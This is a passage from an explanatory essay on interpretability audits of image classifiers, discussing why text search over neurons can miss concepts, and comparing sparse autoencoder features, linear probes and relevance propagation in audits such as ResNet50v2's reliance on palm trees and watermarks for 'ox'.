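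The researchers first trained a two-layer network to tell whether a picture of scattered red and blue pixels also contained a green one. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight from a channel for red and blue and a negative weight from a channel for green. The patches that activated this output most showed only red and blue pixels, so a search for "green" based on those patches would miss it, even though the task depends on green.

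They then tested classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last convolutional layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a patch of 48 × 48 pixels into a random corner. The patch covers less than 5 per cent of the image. These are the average activations over all channels:

| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
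| From the channel's most activating patches | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| From the channel's least activating patches | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches lowered the activation significantly more than random ones in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of the 2,048 channels in the ResNet-50, and 615 of the 768 neurons in a vision transformer. In the ResNet-50, the effect was strong in the first and last stages and weaker in between.

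These averages probably overstate the effect on the classifier's decisions, because they include negative values that a later ReLU can cut to zero. The researchers therefore also counted how often the patches changed the predicted class. For each image that the ResNet-50 had classified correctly, they found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches along the border. The prediction changed for 84 per cent of images, against 8 per cent with random patches. Most of these changes came from new evidence in the patches, since a patch of another animal's face can raise that animal's score. When the researchers prevented any activation from rising, so that the patches could only suppress activations, the prediction changed for 8.2 per cent of images, against 3.5 per cent with random patches.

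In the examples shown, the suppressing patches often came from closely related classes. One channel that helps recognise Border Collies responds less when the image contains features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. A search for "Leonberger" would miss that channel because its top images show Border Collies.

Missing such a neuron can leave a shortcut in place. The researchers trained a skin-lesion classifier on photographs in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, had a coloured patch beside it, and then trained another version with a penalty for using the patch as evidence of a benign lesion. When they put patches beside the malignant lesions instead, this second version recognised only 17 per cent of them, apparently because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising that use as well raised the figure to 43 per cent. Someone who searched for "coloured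 patch" and removed only the neurons that fire on patches could likewise leave the classifier relying on missing patches.

The remedy is to give each neuron a second entry, built from the images with its lowest values. Dreyer and colleagues already do this for transformers. In a ResNet, the values have to come from before the ReLU. In *What is Missing?*, the patches with the lowest values showed several concepts for each of two channels, so these entries would need clustering too.

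### Concepts that the probing dataset lacks

The search can miss a concept that is rare in the images it uses to describe neurons, which are usually not the images the classifier learned from. A concept that appears in one in 10,000 ImageNet photographs occurs about 128 times in the training set but about five times in the validation set. Even if a neuron responds only to that concept, at most about five of its 30 examples can show it.

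The score depends on the other 25 images. If they all show one unrelated concept, the cosine is 0.20, as in the table above. If they have nothing in common, they partly cancel out, and the cosine is 5 / √(5² + 25) = 0.71. The search is therefore more likely to find a neuron with a rare concept and an otherwise random list than one with a strong second preference.

Using the training images as the probing dataset gives the search 26 times as many pictures. It takes correspondingly longer to run, and it doesn't help if the user wants to know how the classifier responds to something those images don't show. In that case the user can collect photographs of the concept, run them through the classifier, and rank the neurons by how well their activations separate them from other photographs, as INVERT does.

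### Concepts spread over many neurons

The search can miss a concept when no single neuron represents it, as in OpenAI's failed search for a San Francisco neuron. Net2Vec, an earlier method cited by Dreyer and colleagues, learns how much weight to give each neuron to detect a concept. It showed that most concepts need several neurons.

A concept can be easy to detect from a layer's activations, yet the search can still miss it. For example, 100 neurons might each have activations that rise by 0.3 standard deviations when there is a watermark and are otherwise independent and normally distributed. Each neuron alone has an AUC of only 0.58 for "watermark", but their sum rises by 0.3 × √100 = 3 standard deviations and has an AUC of 0.98. If 50 of 50,000 images are watermarked, the 30 images that activate one of these neurons most include an average of 0.08 watermarked images. All 100 embeddings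 would therefore describe something else, and neither clustering nor a better encoder would help.

Networks probably differ in how widely they spread information across neurons. Dreyer and colleagues computed each neuron's relevance for the class "ox", meaning how much it contributed to that class's score on a given image. The highest relevance of any one neuron was 60.8 per cent in ResNet50v2 but only 8.0 per cent in VGG16. These figures are for a whole class rather than a single concept, but they suggest that searching for a concept in a single neuron is more promising in the ResNet.

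A linear probe can test for a concept that is spread across neurons. The probe is a simple classifier that learns a weighted sum of all of a layer's activations to separate images with the concept from images without it. It needs labelled images for every concept, which text search was supposed to avoid. Another option is to search learned directions, such as sparse autoencoder features.

### Features without an ordinary name

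A classifier can also group things that people have no common word for. Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron in a ResNet-50 that responds to a mop-like texture and helps to recognise both mops and komondors, the dogs with corded coats. Another responds to a spotted texture shared by burritos and German Shorthaired Pointers. Few people would think to search for either texture. They would be more likely to find the second neuron by using a misclassified photograph of a spotted coat as an image query.

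A concept can have a name and still be missing from a list of labels. When Dreyer and colleagues labelled the neurons relevant to "ox", some matched none of the labels better than an empty prompt. The researchers looked at the pictures and found neurons for palm trees and watermarks, neither of which was on the list. A text search for "palm tree" might well have found the neuron, if anyone had suspected that palm trees mattered. Listing the neurons that match no label is therefore a useful addition to searching.

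### What does an empty result show?

A search comes back empty when no neuron scores above a cutoff, which can happen even if the classifier has learned the concept. The more often such misses occur, the weaker an empty result is as evidence that the classifier hasn't learned a concept. A user can estimate the miss rate by searching for concepts that the classifier is known to have learned.

Suppose a test uses 100 concepts that the classifier has certainly learned and 100 that never appear in its training images, and no neuron passes the cutoff for 30 of the learned concepts and 90 of the others. An empty result is then three times as likely for a concept that the classifier hasn't learned. If the user initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the classifier had learned a concept, an empty result should lower that to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25 per cent. Raising the cutoff makes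 empty results more common in both groups and so weakens them as evidence. The test is also likely to underestimate how often the search misses learned concepts, because the concepts that a classifier has certainly learned tend to be its own classes, which are easier to find than a small artefact in the corner of a photograph.

### Has ResNet50v2 learned Angus and Hereford cattle?

Dreyer and colleagues report that no neuron in ResNet50v2 encodes Angus or Hereford, two breeds of cattle, and suggest that more training data could fill the gap. But they kept only the neurons whose relevance for "ox" ever exceeded about 1 per cent, and gave each one the best of 56 labels if that label's alignment score was at least 0.01. Their evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that neither breed was the best label for any neuron that matters to "ox".

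This method labels neurons instead of searching them, so it can miss a neuron that matches another label better, just as the neuron labelled "cart" didn't turn up under "wheel". The 56 labels included "Black", "Brown", "Short fur", "Face" and "Grazing". Angus cattle are usually black, and Herefords are reddish brown with white faces, so a neuron for either breed could easily have matched one of these broader labels better. The breed names are also ambiguous, since Angus is a man's name and Hereford is an English city, and the prompts didn't mention cattle.

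Most of the other causes could apply as well:

- **Averaging:** a neuron for several breeds might have a few Angus among its 30 crops, and the average would hide them.
- **Top images only:** a neuron might respond to Herefords, but less strongly than to water buffalo.
- **Absence:** the classifier has to tell oxen from water buffalo and bison, and close relatives are where *What is Missing?* found suppression. A neuron for water buffalo that Angus cattle suppress would not have an Angus in its top images.
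- **Probing dataset:** neither breed is an ImageNet class, and there are only 50 validation photographs of oxen. If a tenth of those showed Angus, a perfect Angus neuron would have about five examples from that class.
- **Spreading:** the classifier could recognise an Angus from a combination of neurons for black coats, muzzles and hornless heads.

The breeds themselves have ordinary names, so only the other causes apply to them. Of these, the probing dataset seems the most serious, because it would make the search miss even a neuron devoted to one breed. Counting the Angus and Herefords among the 50 photographs would show how serious the problem is.

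As a quick first check, the user can search all 3,840 neurons for "Angus cattle" and "a Hereford cow", without the relevance filter or the competing labels, and look at the top ten. A stronger check uses about 100 photographs of each breed and 100 of other cattle of similar colour in similar fields. The user runs these through the classifier and computes the AUC for how well each neuron separates each breed from the other cattle, using activations from before the ReLU so that suppression shows up as a low AUC. With 100 photographs on each side, the best of 3,840 unrelated neurons would reach an AUC of about 0.65 by chance, so the user has to test any promising neuron again on new photographs.

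A linear probe on the last stage would then test whether information about the breed is spread over many neurons. Because the probe has 2,048 inputs and only a few hundred photographs to train on, it should be judged only by its accuracy on photographs held back from training. A second probe, for water buffalo, which the labelling did find, would check that the method works with this many pictures. If that probe succeeds, the ones for Angus and Hereford do no better than guessing, and no single neuron stands out, the last stage probably doesn't distinguish these breeds from similar cattle. To find out whether more training data would help, the first step is to measure how often the classifier recognises an Angus or a Hereford as an ox, since it may do that perfectly well without distinguishing the breed.

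## Does it help to search learned features or directions instead of neurons?

Text search can rank anything that has a set of top images, including a weighted combination of neurons. An investigator can use a sparse autoencoder to learn thousands of these combinations without choosing concepts in advance, or can choose a concept and fit one combination to examples of it. Either approach might find a concept that no single neuron represents cleanly.

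### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that copies a layer's activations by way of a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Its encoder turns the activations, a, into feature activations, z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximate copy, â:

z = σ(E(a − b))

â = Dz + b

Training sets the matrices E and D and the vector b so that â is close to a. The sparsity rule, σ, sets most entries of z to zero. Each column of D is a direction in the layer's space, and these directions together are called the dictionary. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up a few directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

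The standard sparse autoencoder uses a ReLU and a training penalty on the sum of the feature activations. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps only the K largest activations for each input. BatchTopK applies that limit to a whole batch, so one image can use more features than another. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. A Matryoshka autoencoder nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains even the smallest to roughly reconstruct the input by itself.

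An imaginary layer of two neurons shows why features could suit a search better. Neuron 1 responds to watermarks and terriers, and neuron 2 responds to fences and terriers. A TopK autoencoder with K = 1 has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Its encoder multiplies the activations by each direction and keeps the largest result:

| Photograph | Activations | Product with each direction | Feature kept | Copy |
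|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | (6, 0) | 6, 0, 4.3 | 1 | (6, 0) |
| Fence | (0, 6) | 0, 6, 4.3 | 2 | (0, 6) |
| Terrier | (5, 5) | 5, 5, 7.1 | 3 | (5, 5) |

Both neurons are polysemantic, but each feature represents one concept, so averaging a feature's top images doesn't hide any concepts. However, the autoencoder can't recover a distinction that the layer has lost. If a photograph of a watermark on a fence produces the same activations as a terrier, (5, 5), the autoencoder encodes it as a terrier.

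### The search stays the same

The program computes an embedding from each feature's 30 top images and ranks the features by alignment score, exactly as it does for neurons. Before the first query, someone also has to train the autoencoder, and the program has to build a larger table of embeddings. With eight features per neuron, the last stage of a ResNet-50 has 16,384 features, so the program has to encode 491,520 crops. Each new search term still takes very little computation.

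A longer table is also more likely to contain a good match by chance. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched human-annotated concepts with the features of an untrained autoencoder with random weights. The best matches improved steadily as the number of features grew from 128 to 4,096. A user could run a text query on an untrained autoencoder of the same size and treat its highest alignment score as the score that chance alone can produce.

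There is little direct evidence that text search works better on features than on neurons. In the CSP experiments, SemanticLens's labels scored much higher for TopK autoencoder features than for ResNet-50 neurons, but only slightly higher for standard autoencoder features. Both autoencoders were also trained to reconstruct activations from CLIP, not ResNet-50. The higher TopK score could therefore come from the different model, the sparsity rule or the use of features.

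### How well do features match concepts that people have annotated?

Klotz and colleagues trained autoencoders on the final image vectors of CLIP and DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. They used photographs from CUB, in which people have annotated birds with 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and COCO, which has everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. For each concept, they looked for the feature whose firing best matched the annotations, measured by F1. They also tried combining up to three features.

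Combinations of features matched the annotations better than the best single feature for every type of autoencoder and both collections, but still did much worse than a linear probe trained on the same vectors. The vectors therefore contained the information, but the autoencoders had turned only part of it into features that matched the annotations.

A feature can match an annotation because of something that usually appears with the concept. The top images for one feature that matched "sports ball" were four tennis scenes, and only two of them clearly showed a ball. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to change one attribute of a bird or remove one kind of object from a scene. After checking the edits, they kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. They counted how often the matched features switched on or off as they should.

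Trained autoencoders did much better on this test than untrained ones, which scored close to zero. But when an edit didn't change an attribute, the features matched to that attribute still changed state 21 per cent of the time for birds and 12 per cent for scenes.

When TopK autoencoders were trained on CLIP's vectors for the bird photographs, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. If a user keeps adding features until one fits "watermark", that feature may match only by coincidence.

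Rare concepts were also a problem. Very few birds in CUB have purple underparts, and the features matched to that attribute had no such bird among their four top images. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately on average, so giving a rare concept its own direction reduces the error very little. This matters to auditors, who are often looking for small artefacts such as watermarks.

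### What splitting does to a search

An autoencoder can split one concept over several features. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs have watermarks. One feature fires only on 40 of these that have diagonal lettering, a second only on another 35 that have a logo in the corner, and a third only on another 20 that have a repeated pattern. Their F1 scores are 0.57, 0.52 and 0.33, but a rule that fires when any of the three does would score 0.97.

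A search that returns only the best match would find the feature for diagonal lettering and miss 60 of the 100 watermarks. The user couldn't tell this from the feature's top images, because all of them show watermarks. A ranked list works better, since the embeddings of all three features should lie near "watermark", but the user has to decide how far down the list to look.

Merging the ten features that individually match a concept best works poorly. When Klotz and colleagues did this for COCO concepts, the F1 of a Matryoshka autoencoder with 2,048 features was only 0.16 above that of an untrained one, compared with 0.40 when they chose the features one at a time. Their procedure picks the best feature, sets aside the concept's images on which it fires, then repeats with the remaining images until another feature no longer improves the F1. A user with some labelled photographs could apply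 this procedure to the top 50 results of a text search.

The procedure combines features with "or", so it suits a concept that comes in several kinds. Klotz and colleagues also give the example of "striped belly" splitting into a feature for stripes and one for bellies. Combining these with "or" would accept a striped wing or a plain belly. They should be combined with "and", which a user can do by looking for images on which both features fire.

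Splitting can also cause a general feature to miss some of the images it should fire on, which researchers call feature absorption. If an autoencoder has one feature for dogs and another for komondors, the dog feature may not fire on komondors because the other feature already accounts for them. A search for "dog" would still return the dog feature, and its top images would still look right.

### Why a single object can have several features

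Autoencoders for vision models often process an image one patch at a time. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that this encourages autoencoders to split one concept across several features. The training loss adds up a separate term for each patch, so shuffling the patches doesn't change it. A feature that covers a whole staircase therefore has no advantage over several features that each cover scattered pieces of it. Yet neighbouring patches usually show the same thing, and Mencattini and colleagues confirmed that the activations of neighbouring patches in DINOv2 are also related.

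Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, describes each patch with two sets of feature activations. The encoder estimates a smooth part, s, from the neighbouring patches, and a local part, r, from whatever the smooth part fails to explain. Training adds a penalty that includes

Σ wᵢⱼ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring patches and wᵢⱼ is the weight of each pair. Using different smooth features for two neighbouring patches now has a cost. A second penalty encourages the local part to differ between neighbours, so that it can represent edges and small objects.

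Mencattini and colleagues tested this on DINOv2 with ADE20K, a set of scene images with a label for every pixel. For each class, they found the feature that detected it best and divided its F1 by that of a linear probe. The best single feature averaged 57.5 per cent of the probe's F1 with an ordinary TopK autoencoder and 65.4 per cent with Spatial-SAE. Spatial-SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately than the ordinary autoencoder did, mostly in fine detail.

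The improvement supports their argument, but it closes only about a fifth of the gap to the probe. On synthetic data, where they could compare the same two-part design with and without the penalties, the penalties raised F1 by at most 6.9 percentage points. Treating patches as independent is therefore one of several causes of splitting. It can't explain the results of Klotz and colleagues, who gave their autoencoders one vector per image.

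Holes in a feature may matter less for search than these scores suggest. If the program pools by maximum, a feature that fires on only part of a staircase can still have staircases as its top images. But the crops would show smaller pieces, and the encoder might place a close-up of two steps nearer to "planks" than to "staircase".

### Do people find the features interpretable?

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, scored the features of 27 autoencoders, covering three designs, three vision models and three sets of photographs. They divided each image into 16 squares and had a separate model describe each square. A language model, which did most of the judging, read the descriptions for five of a feature's top images, along with the feature's activations, and proposed what the feature responds to. It then used this explanation to predict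 the activations on five other top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

The autoencoders' average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the descriptions reduced one autoencoder's score from 0.35 to about zero, so the descriptions did carry useful information. A low score doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless, because the description of a square may leave out what the feature responds to, or the language model may reason badly.

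Sixteen people did the same task for two features, one for branches and one for water. Their average scores were 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Over 14 images, people's scores correlated with the model's at 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This is some reason to trust the automated score, but two features are too few to show how interpretable people find autoencoder features in general.

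Other measures ranked the autoencoders differently. The autoencoder with the best prediction score, 0.43, scored only 0.001 on a measure of how similar each feature's top images are. The one with the best similarity score, 0.106, scored 0.16 for prediction. All 27 reproduced the activations fairly well, so accurate reproduction doesn't guarantee features that a person can name. A user choosing an autoencoder for text search would do better to test it on a few dozen known concepts than to rely on any of these measures.

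The main comparison includes no scores for the original neurons, so it doesn't show whether the features are better. One could test this on a ResNet-50 by adding watermarks to half of a set of new photographs, which would give exact labels, and then comparing the top neuron with the top feature for the query "watermark".

### Starting from examples of the concept

A linear probe avoids splitting because it learns how to combine the neurons for a given concept. Given the layer's activations a, training adjusts weights w and a constant c to make w · a + c positive for images with the concept and negative for similar images without it.

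The vector w is a direction in the layer's space, and w · a gives one value per image, so a user can inspect the direction's top images and compute its correlation with the concept, as for a neuron. The probe doesn't use an image-text encoder, so the encoder's mistakes don't affect it. However, it can learn any other difference between the two groups of images. For example, if the watermarked photographs all come from one agency that mostly supplies sunny landscapes, the probe may learn to detect sunny landscapes.

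Labelled examples also help with language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, uses probes to choose a small set of autoencoder features in SDXL-Turbo, a model that generates images from text. The method first generates pictures of a concept with prompts such as "a horse in the jungle", and a segmentation model outlines the horse. Each feature is then scored by how much larger its share of the total activation is inside these outlines than inside those of other objects. The method trains a probe on only the k highest-scoring features to separate patches inside the outline from patches outside it.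 A binary search finds the smallest k, up to 64, that gives at least 95 per cent of the accuracy of a probe with all the features.

Taking both groups of patches from the same pictures is a good precaution, because the two groups then share a style and a setting. The binary search assumes that adding features never lowers the accuracy, which may not always hold.

Baker tested the selected features on 20 kinds of object by suppressing them while the generator ran. With the strength of suppression set automatically, a separate classifier no longer recognised the object in 68 per cent of the pictures that should have shown it, and it still recognised 99 per cent of the other objects. An older method, SAeUron, scored 72 and 98 per cent on the same two measures. It generates pictures at many settings, which takes about 9,000 times as much computation as selecting features with ESSI.

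ESSI saves less computation when it also generates pictures to tune the strength. Its removal rate then rises to 83 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for SAeUron, and it uses about an eighth of the computation. Two other methods that fit simple classifiers to stored activations used almost the same amount of computation as ESSI and gave similar results. The efficiency therefore comes mainly from reusing the activations, not from how ESSI chooses features.

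The same steps should work for an image classifier with an autoencoder, using photographs or generated images, but Baker didn't test that. Outlining the concept could be difficult for a faint watermark. Computation is a minor expense, since ESSI's feature selection takes 28 trillion operations per concept, which a modern graphics card can do in seconds. Getting suitable examples is the larger cost:

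| What the user searches or fits | Needed in advance | Work for a new concept |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Images and an image-text encoder | Type a word |
| Autoencoder features | The same, plus a trained autoencoder | Type a word |
| A linear probe | Only the classifier | Find or generate images with and without the concept, then train the probe |
| A small set of features, as in ESSI | A trained autoencoder, an image generator and a segmentation model | Generate images, outline the concept and train several probes |

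An engineer with many suspicions to check can search by text first, then use probes only for the few concepts that matter most, including any for which the text search found nothing.

### Are neurons better than they look?

All this effort assumes that neurons are a poor unit to search. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had misread the evidence for that assumption. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of that evidence in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable at the time. Cammarata describes 99 to 100 per cent of them as easily interpretable after ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, with its size and training data unchanged.

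In the essay, Cammarata also reinterprets a famous neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and now thinks it detects the V shape they share. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press report on the essay, adds that flames and the pointed faces of foxes also activate the neuron, while round shapes suppress it. In another experiment that 高 describes, Cammarata reduced one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The ten neurons covered broader concepts, such as curves at any angle, rather than mixing unrelated things. Cammarata also found that autoencoder features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, although people hope autoencoders will produce narrower features.

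These results do concern image classifiers, but Cammarata calls the essay reporting them informal and a working hypothesis. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. "Easily interpretable" is also a looser standard than agreement with annotated concepts. Auditors seldom get to choose the architecture, and Cammarata found that InceptionV1's original design still produces messy deep layers when retrained. The improved version therefore doesn't show that the neurons of an existing classifier are easy to search.

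A neuron can be hard to find by text even when a person studying it may see a single concept. If the top images of the V-shape neuron are half cats and half cars, its embedding averages the two and lies between "cat" and "car". A search for either word could return it, but a search for "V shape" would work only if the encoder recognises that shape in such different crops.

Much of the other recent evidence for neurons comes from language models. Cammarata's estimate that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job is for the language model Qwen3-32B, and it counts positive and negative activations separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in language models give as sparse a description as autoencoder features. These findings may not carry over to image classifiers, which have different architectures and learn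 a different task.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, also studied language models. They examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron fires on text about a password-cracking tool and on text about the Bible, but in both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. A search based on what activates this neuron would still find two topics. The equivalent check in an image classifier is which class scores a neuron raises, which can't be seen from its top images.

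## Does finding a neuron show that the classifier relies on the concept?

It doesn't, because a search for "watermark" only compares the word with the pictures that activate each neuron. Even a correct result doesn't show that watermarks affect whether the classifier answers "ox".

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes four channels in one layer of a VGG-16 that all respond to buttons or keys. A search for "button" could return any of them. On a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons count in favour of "remote control", and a channel for keyboard layouts counts against it. On one of a laptop, the keyboard channel counts in favour of "laptop computer", and the round-button channels count against it. The fourth channel matters for "typewriter keyboard",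 but it contributes little or nothing to either of these answers, even though it is active on both photographs.

To find out whether a classifier relies on a concept, an investigator has to measure how much the neuron contributes to a class score, then check what happens when the neuron or the concept is removed.

### Tracing a class score back to the neurons

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which SemanticLens uses to crop images, also measures contributions. Instead of a neuron's activation, it then starts from the score for "ox" on one photograph and divides that score backwards through the layers in the same way. The quantity it passes back is called relevance. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, the share that goes to unit i in the previous layer is

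Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σ aw) × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to unit j, and the sum runs over all the units that feed into j. The relevance of unit i is the total of the shares it receives. The program calculates a channel's relevance by adding up the relevance at all its grid positions. No relevance is lost between layers, so the relevance in every layer adds up to the original score.

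Imagine a classifier whose last layer computes the score for "ox" from only three neurons:

| Neuron | Activation | Weight for "ox" | Relevance | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horns | 6 | 1.5 | 9 | 90% |
| Watermarks | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% |
| Snow | 2 | −0.5 | −1 | −10% |

The score is 10. Snow has negative relevance because it counts against "ox". If the watermark neuron had a weight of 2 for "safe", the same activation on the same photograph would give it a relevance of 8 for that class. Relevance is therefore specific to one neuron, one image and one class.

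When CRP reaches a layer, it can set the relevance of every neuron but one to zero and continue to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows which part of the photograph supplied that neuron's contribution to "ox". This is useful for polysemantic neurons. If a neuron responds to both watermarks and chain-link fences, its relevance alone doesn't show which of them raised the score, but the heatmap shows whether the relevance falls on the watermark or on a fence behind the animal.

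Relevance can also help show what a classifier uses a neuron for. Achtibat and colleagues looked at several channels that respond to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The images that most strongly activated these channels suggested that they detect white strokes. The images on which the channels had the highest relevance showed that the classifier mostly uses them to detect white strokes in writing.

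To test whether such explanations help people recognise what a classifier relies on, Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which used a black border around the image as evidence. They showed each person explanations from one of five methods, with 25 people per method, and asked whether the border had influenced the prediction. With CRP, people recognised the influence in 89 per cent of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 73 per cent of the cases where it didn't. With the next best method, a type of heatmap called Grad-CAM, the figures were 75 and 53 per cent. Even with CRP, people who had been told which artefact to look for wrongly reported an influence in more than a quarter of the cases where there was none.

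### Relevance and switching a neuron off

Relevance divides up a score that the classifier has already computed. The alternative is to set the neuron's activation to zero, rerun the rest of the network, and see how the score changes.

In the last stage of a ResNet-50, the two approaches agree because only a weighted sum follows. Switching off the watermark neuron in the table lowers the score from 10 to 8, and this drop of 2 equals the neuron's relevance. In earlier layers, the approaches can disagree. Suppose a later unit outputs the larger of two neurons' activations, and both are 4. Switching off either neuron leaves the output at 4, so neither seems to matter. But their relevances must add up to 4, so at least one of them has positive relevance.

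Switching off a neuron can also change the output by more than the neuron's relevance. Suppose the later unit adds the two activations and outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds 5, which is 3 here. Switching off either neuron lowers the output from 3 to zero, but the formula above gives each neuron a relevance of only 1.5. Relevance describes how the classifier produced the score, while switching a neuron off tests whether the classifier could have produced it without that neuron.

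Neither number is enough if it is calculated for only one class. The imagined watermark neuron has the same weight for all 1,000 classes, so it doesn't affect the probabilities, but both numbers would make it seem to matter for "ox". An auditor should therefore compare a neuron's relevance for "ox" with its relevance for competing classes.

Achtibat and colleagues used both approaches on the photograph of the safe. They found the 20 channels with the most relevance in the area of the watermark and set them to zero one after another. These channels had helped the classifier recognise the safe, but it could still do so without them. The classifier may depend more on the watermark in other photographs.

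One of these channels was also relevant for "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", whose photographs had similar watermarks. For other classes, the classifier uses the same channel legitimately, to recognise a puma's whiskers or the threads of a spider's web. Removing the channel would stop the classifier from using it to detect watermarks, but also from using it to detect whiskers and webs.

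### The audit of "ox"

Dreyer and colleagues combined text search with relevance to check how ResNet50v2 recognises an ox. They started with a list of 16 valid concepts, including "curved horns", "wide muzzle" and "large muscular body", and a list of 19 spurious ones, including "grassland", "cart", "wheel", "palm tree", "Indian person" and "copyright watermark". The researchers included palm trees and watermarks because they had already found them among the neurons that matched no label, and a list written from scratch might have left them out.

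For each neuron in the last stage, the program computes the alignment score with every phrase and keeps the highest score from each list. It also computes the neuron's relevance for "ox" on the test photographs of oxen and keeps the highest value. The audit excludes neurons whose relevance never reaches 2.8 per cent. The rest appear as dots on a chart, with the valid score on one axis and the spurious score on the other. Relevance doesn't affect these scores, but more relevant neurons have larger dots.

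The chart includes neurons for "short, rough fur" and "curved horns", as one would hope. It also includes neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people. Many of the training photographs show Indian people ploughing fields with oxen. Since each dot shows a neuron's highest relevance on any photograph, the chart doesn't distinguish a palm tree neuron that contributes to most ox photographs from one that contributes to a single photograph with a large palm tree in it. The average relevance would help to separate them.

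In the last step of the audit, Dreyer and colleagues tested the concepts directly. They used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of the spurious concepts without an ox, then compared the classifier's "ox" scores on these and on real photographs of oxen. For pictures of a single concept (an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart), the AUC was above 0.98, so a real ox nearly always scored higher. For pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the classifier's top five classes for over half of these pictures.

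The last layer adds up the contributions of different concepts, so three spurious concepts together can raise a picture's score to the level of a real ox even if one alone can't. Suppose real oxen score between 12 and 20, an empty scene scores 2, and each of the three concepts adds 4. A picture with one of them scores 6, below any real ox, but a picture with all three scores 14. Testing spurious concepts one at a time can therefore make a classifier look safer than it is.

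The same audit of a VGG-16 found neurons for carts and savanna, but no palm-tree neuron with much relevance for "ox". This suggests that palm trees should affect the VGG-16 less than the ResNet. When the generated pictures showed an Indian person pulling a cart through a savanna, the AUC was below 0.9 for both classifiers. When palm trees replaced the savanna, the ResNet reacted much more strongly than the VGG-16. This is better evidence than either the chart or the pictures alone, because the difference between the classifiers could be predicted from their neurons.

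Checking the generated pictures for oxen would make the case stronger, since an image generator could easily put one in front of a cart. So would switching off the palm tree neuron and running the classifier on the pictures again. If the "ox" scores stay high, the classifier relies on palm trees mainly through other neurons.

An engineer can also start with a neuron and look for the classes that use it. The palm tree neuron is also highly relevant to "thatch", "bell cote" and "swimming trunks". The neuron for Indian people is relevant to "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw", and the watermark neuron is relevant to "Lakeland terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe". One search for "watermark" can therefore expose problems in classes nobody suspected.

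### Steel drums, shovels and screwdrivers

Photographs of a steel drum, a Caribbean instrument, often include the player, which would explain why the neuron for dark skin contributes to that class. The classifier might be worse at recognising a steel drum when a light-skinned person plays it, or might mistake a wok for one when a dark-skinned person is holding it. Relevance doesn't show how large either effect is, but testing the classifier on photographs of different people with the same drum would.

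Dreyer and colleagues audited 26 further ImageNet classes, including "steel drum". They wrote about 15 valid phrases for each class and looked at how well the most relevant neurons matched them. In every class, some relevant neurons encoded spurious or background concepts, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

How bad this looks depends partly on which phrases are listed as valid for each class. The phrases for "red fox" include "Running through snow" and "Camouflaged in grass", and those for "pier" include "Open water view". Snow therefore counts as valid evidence of a fox but not of a shovel, although in both cases it is just a setting where the thing is often photographed. A neuron can also get a low valid score because nobody thought of the right phrase, or because the encoder misplaces it. For these classes, the audit shows that neurons for snow or children contribute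 to the score on at least one photograph. A test with pictures, as for "ox", would be needed to find out whether the classifier could answer "shovel" for a snowy garden without one.

### Repairing a melanoma classifier

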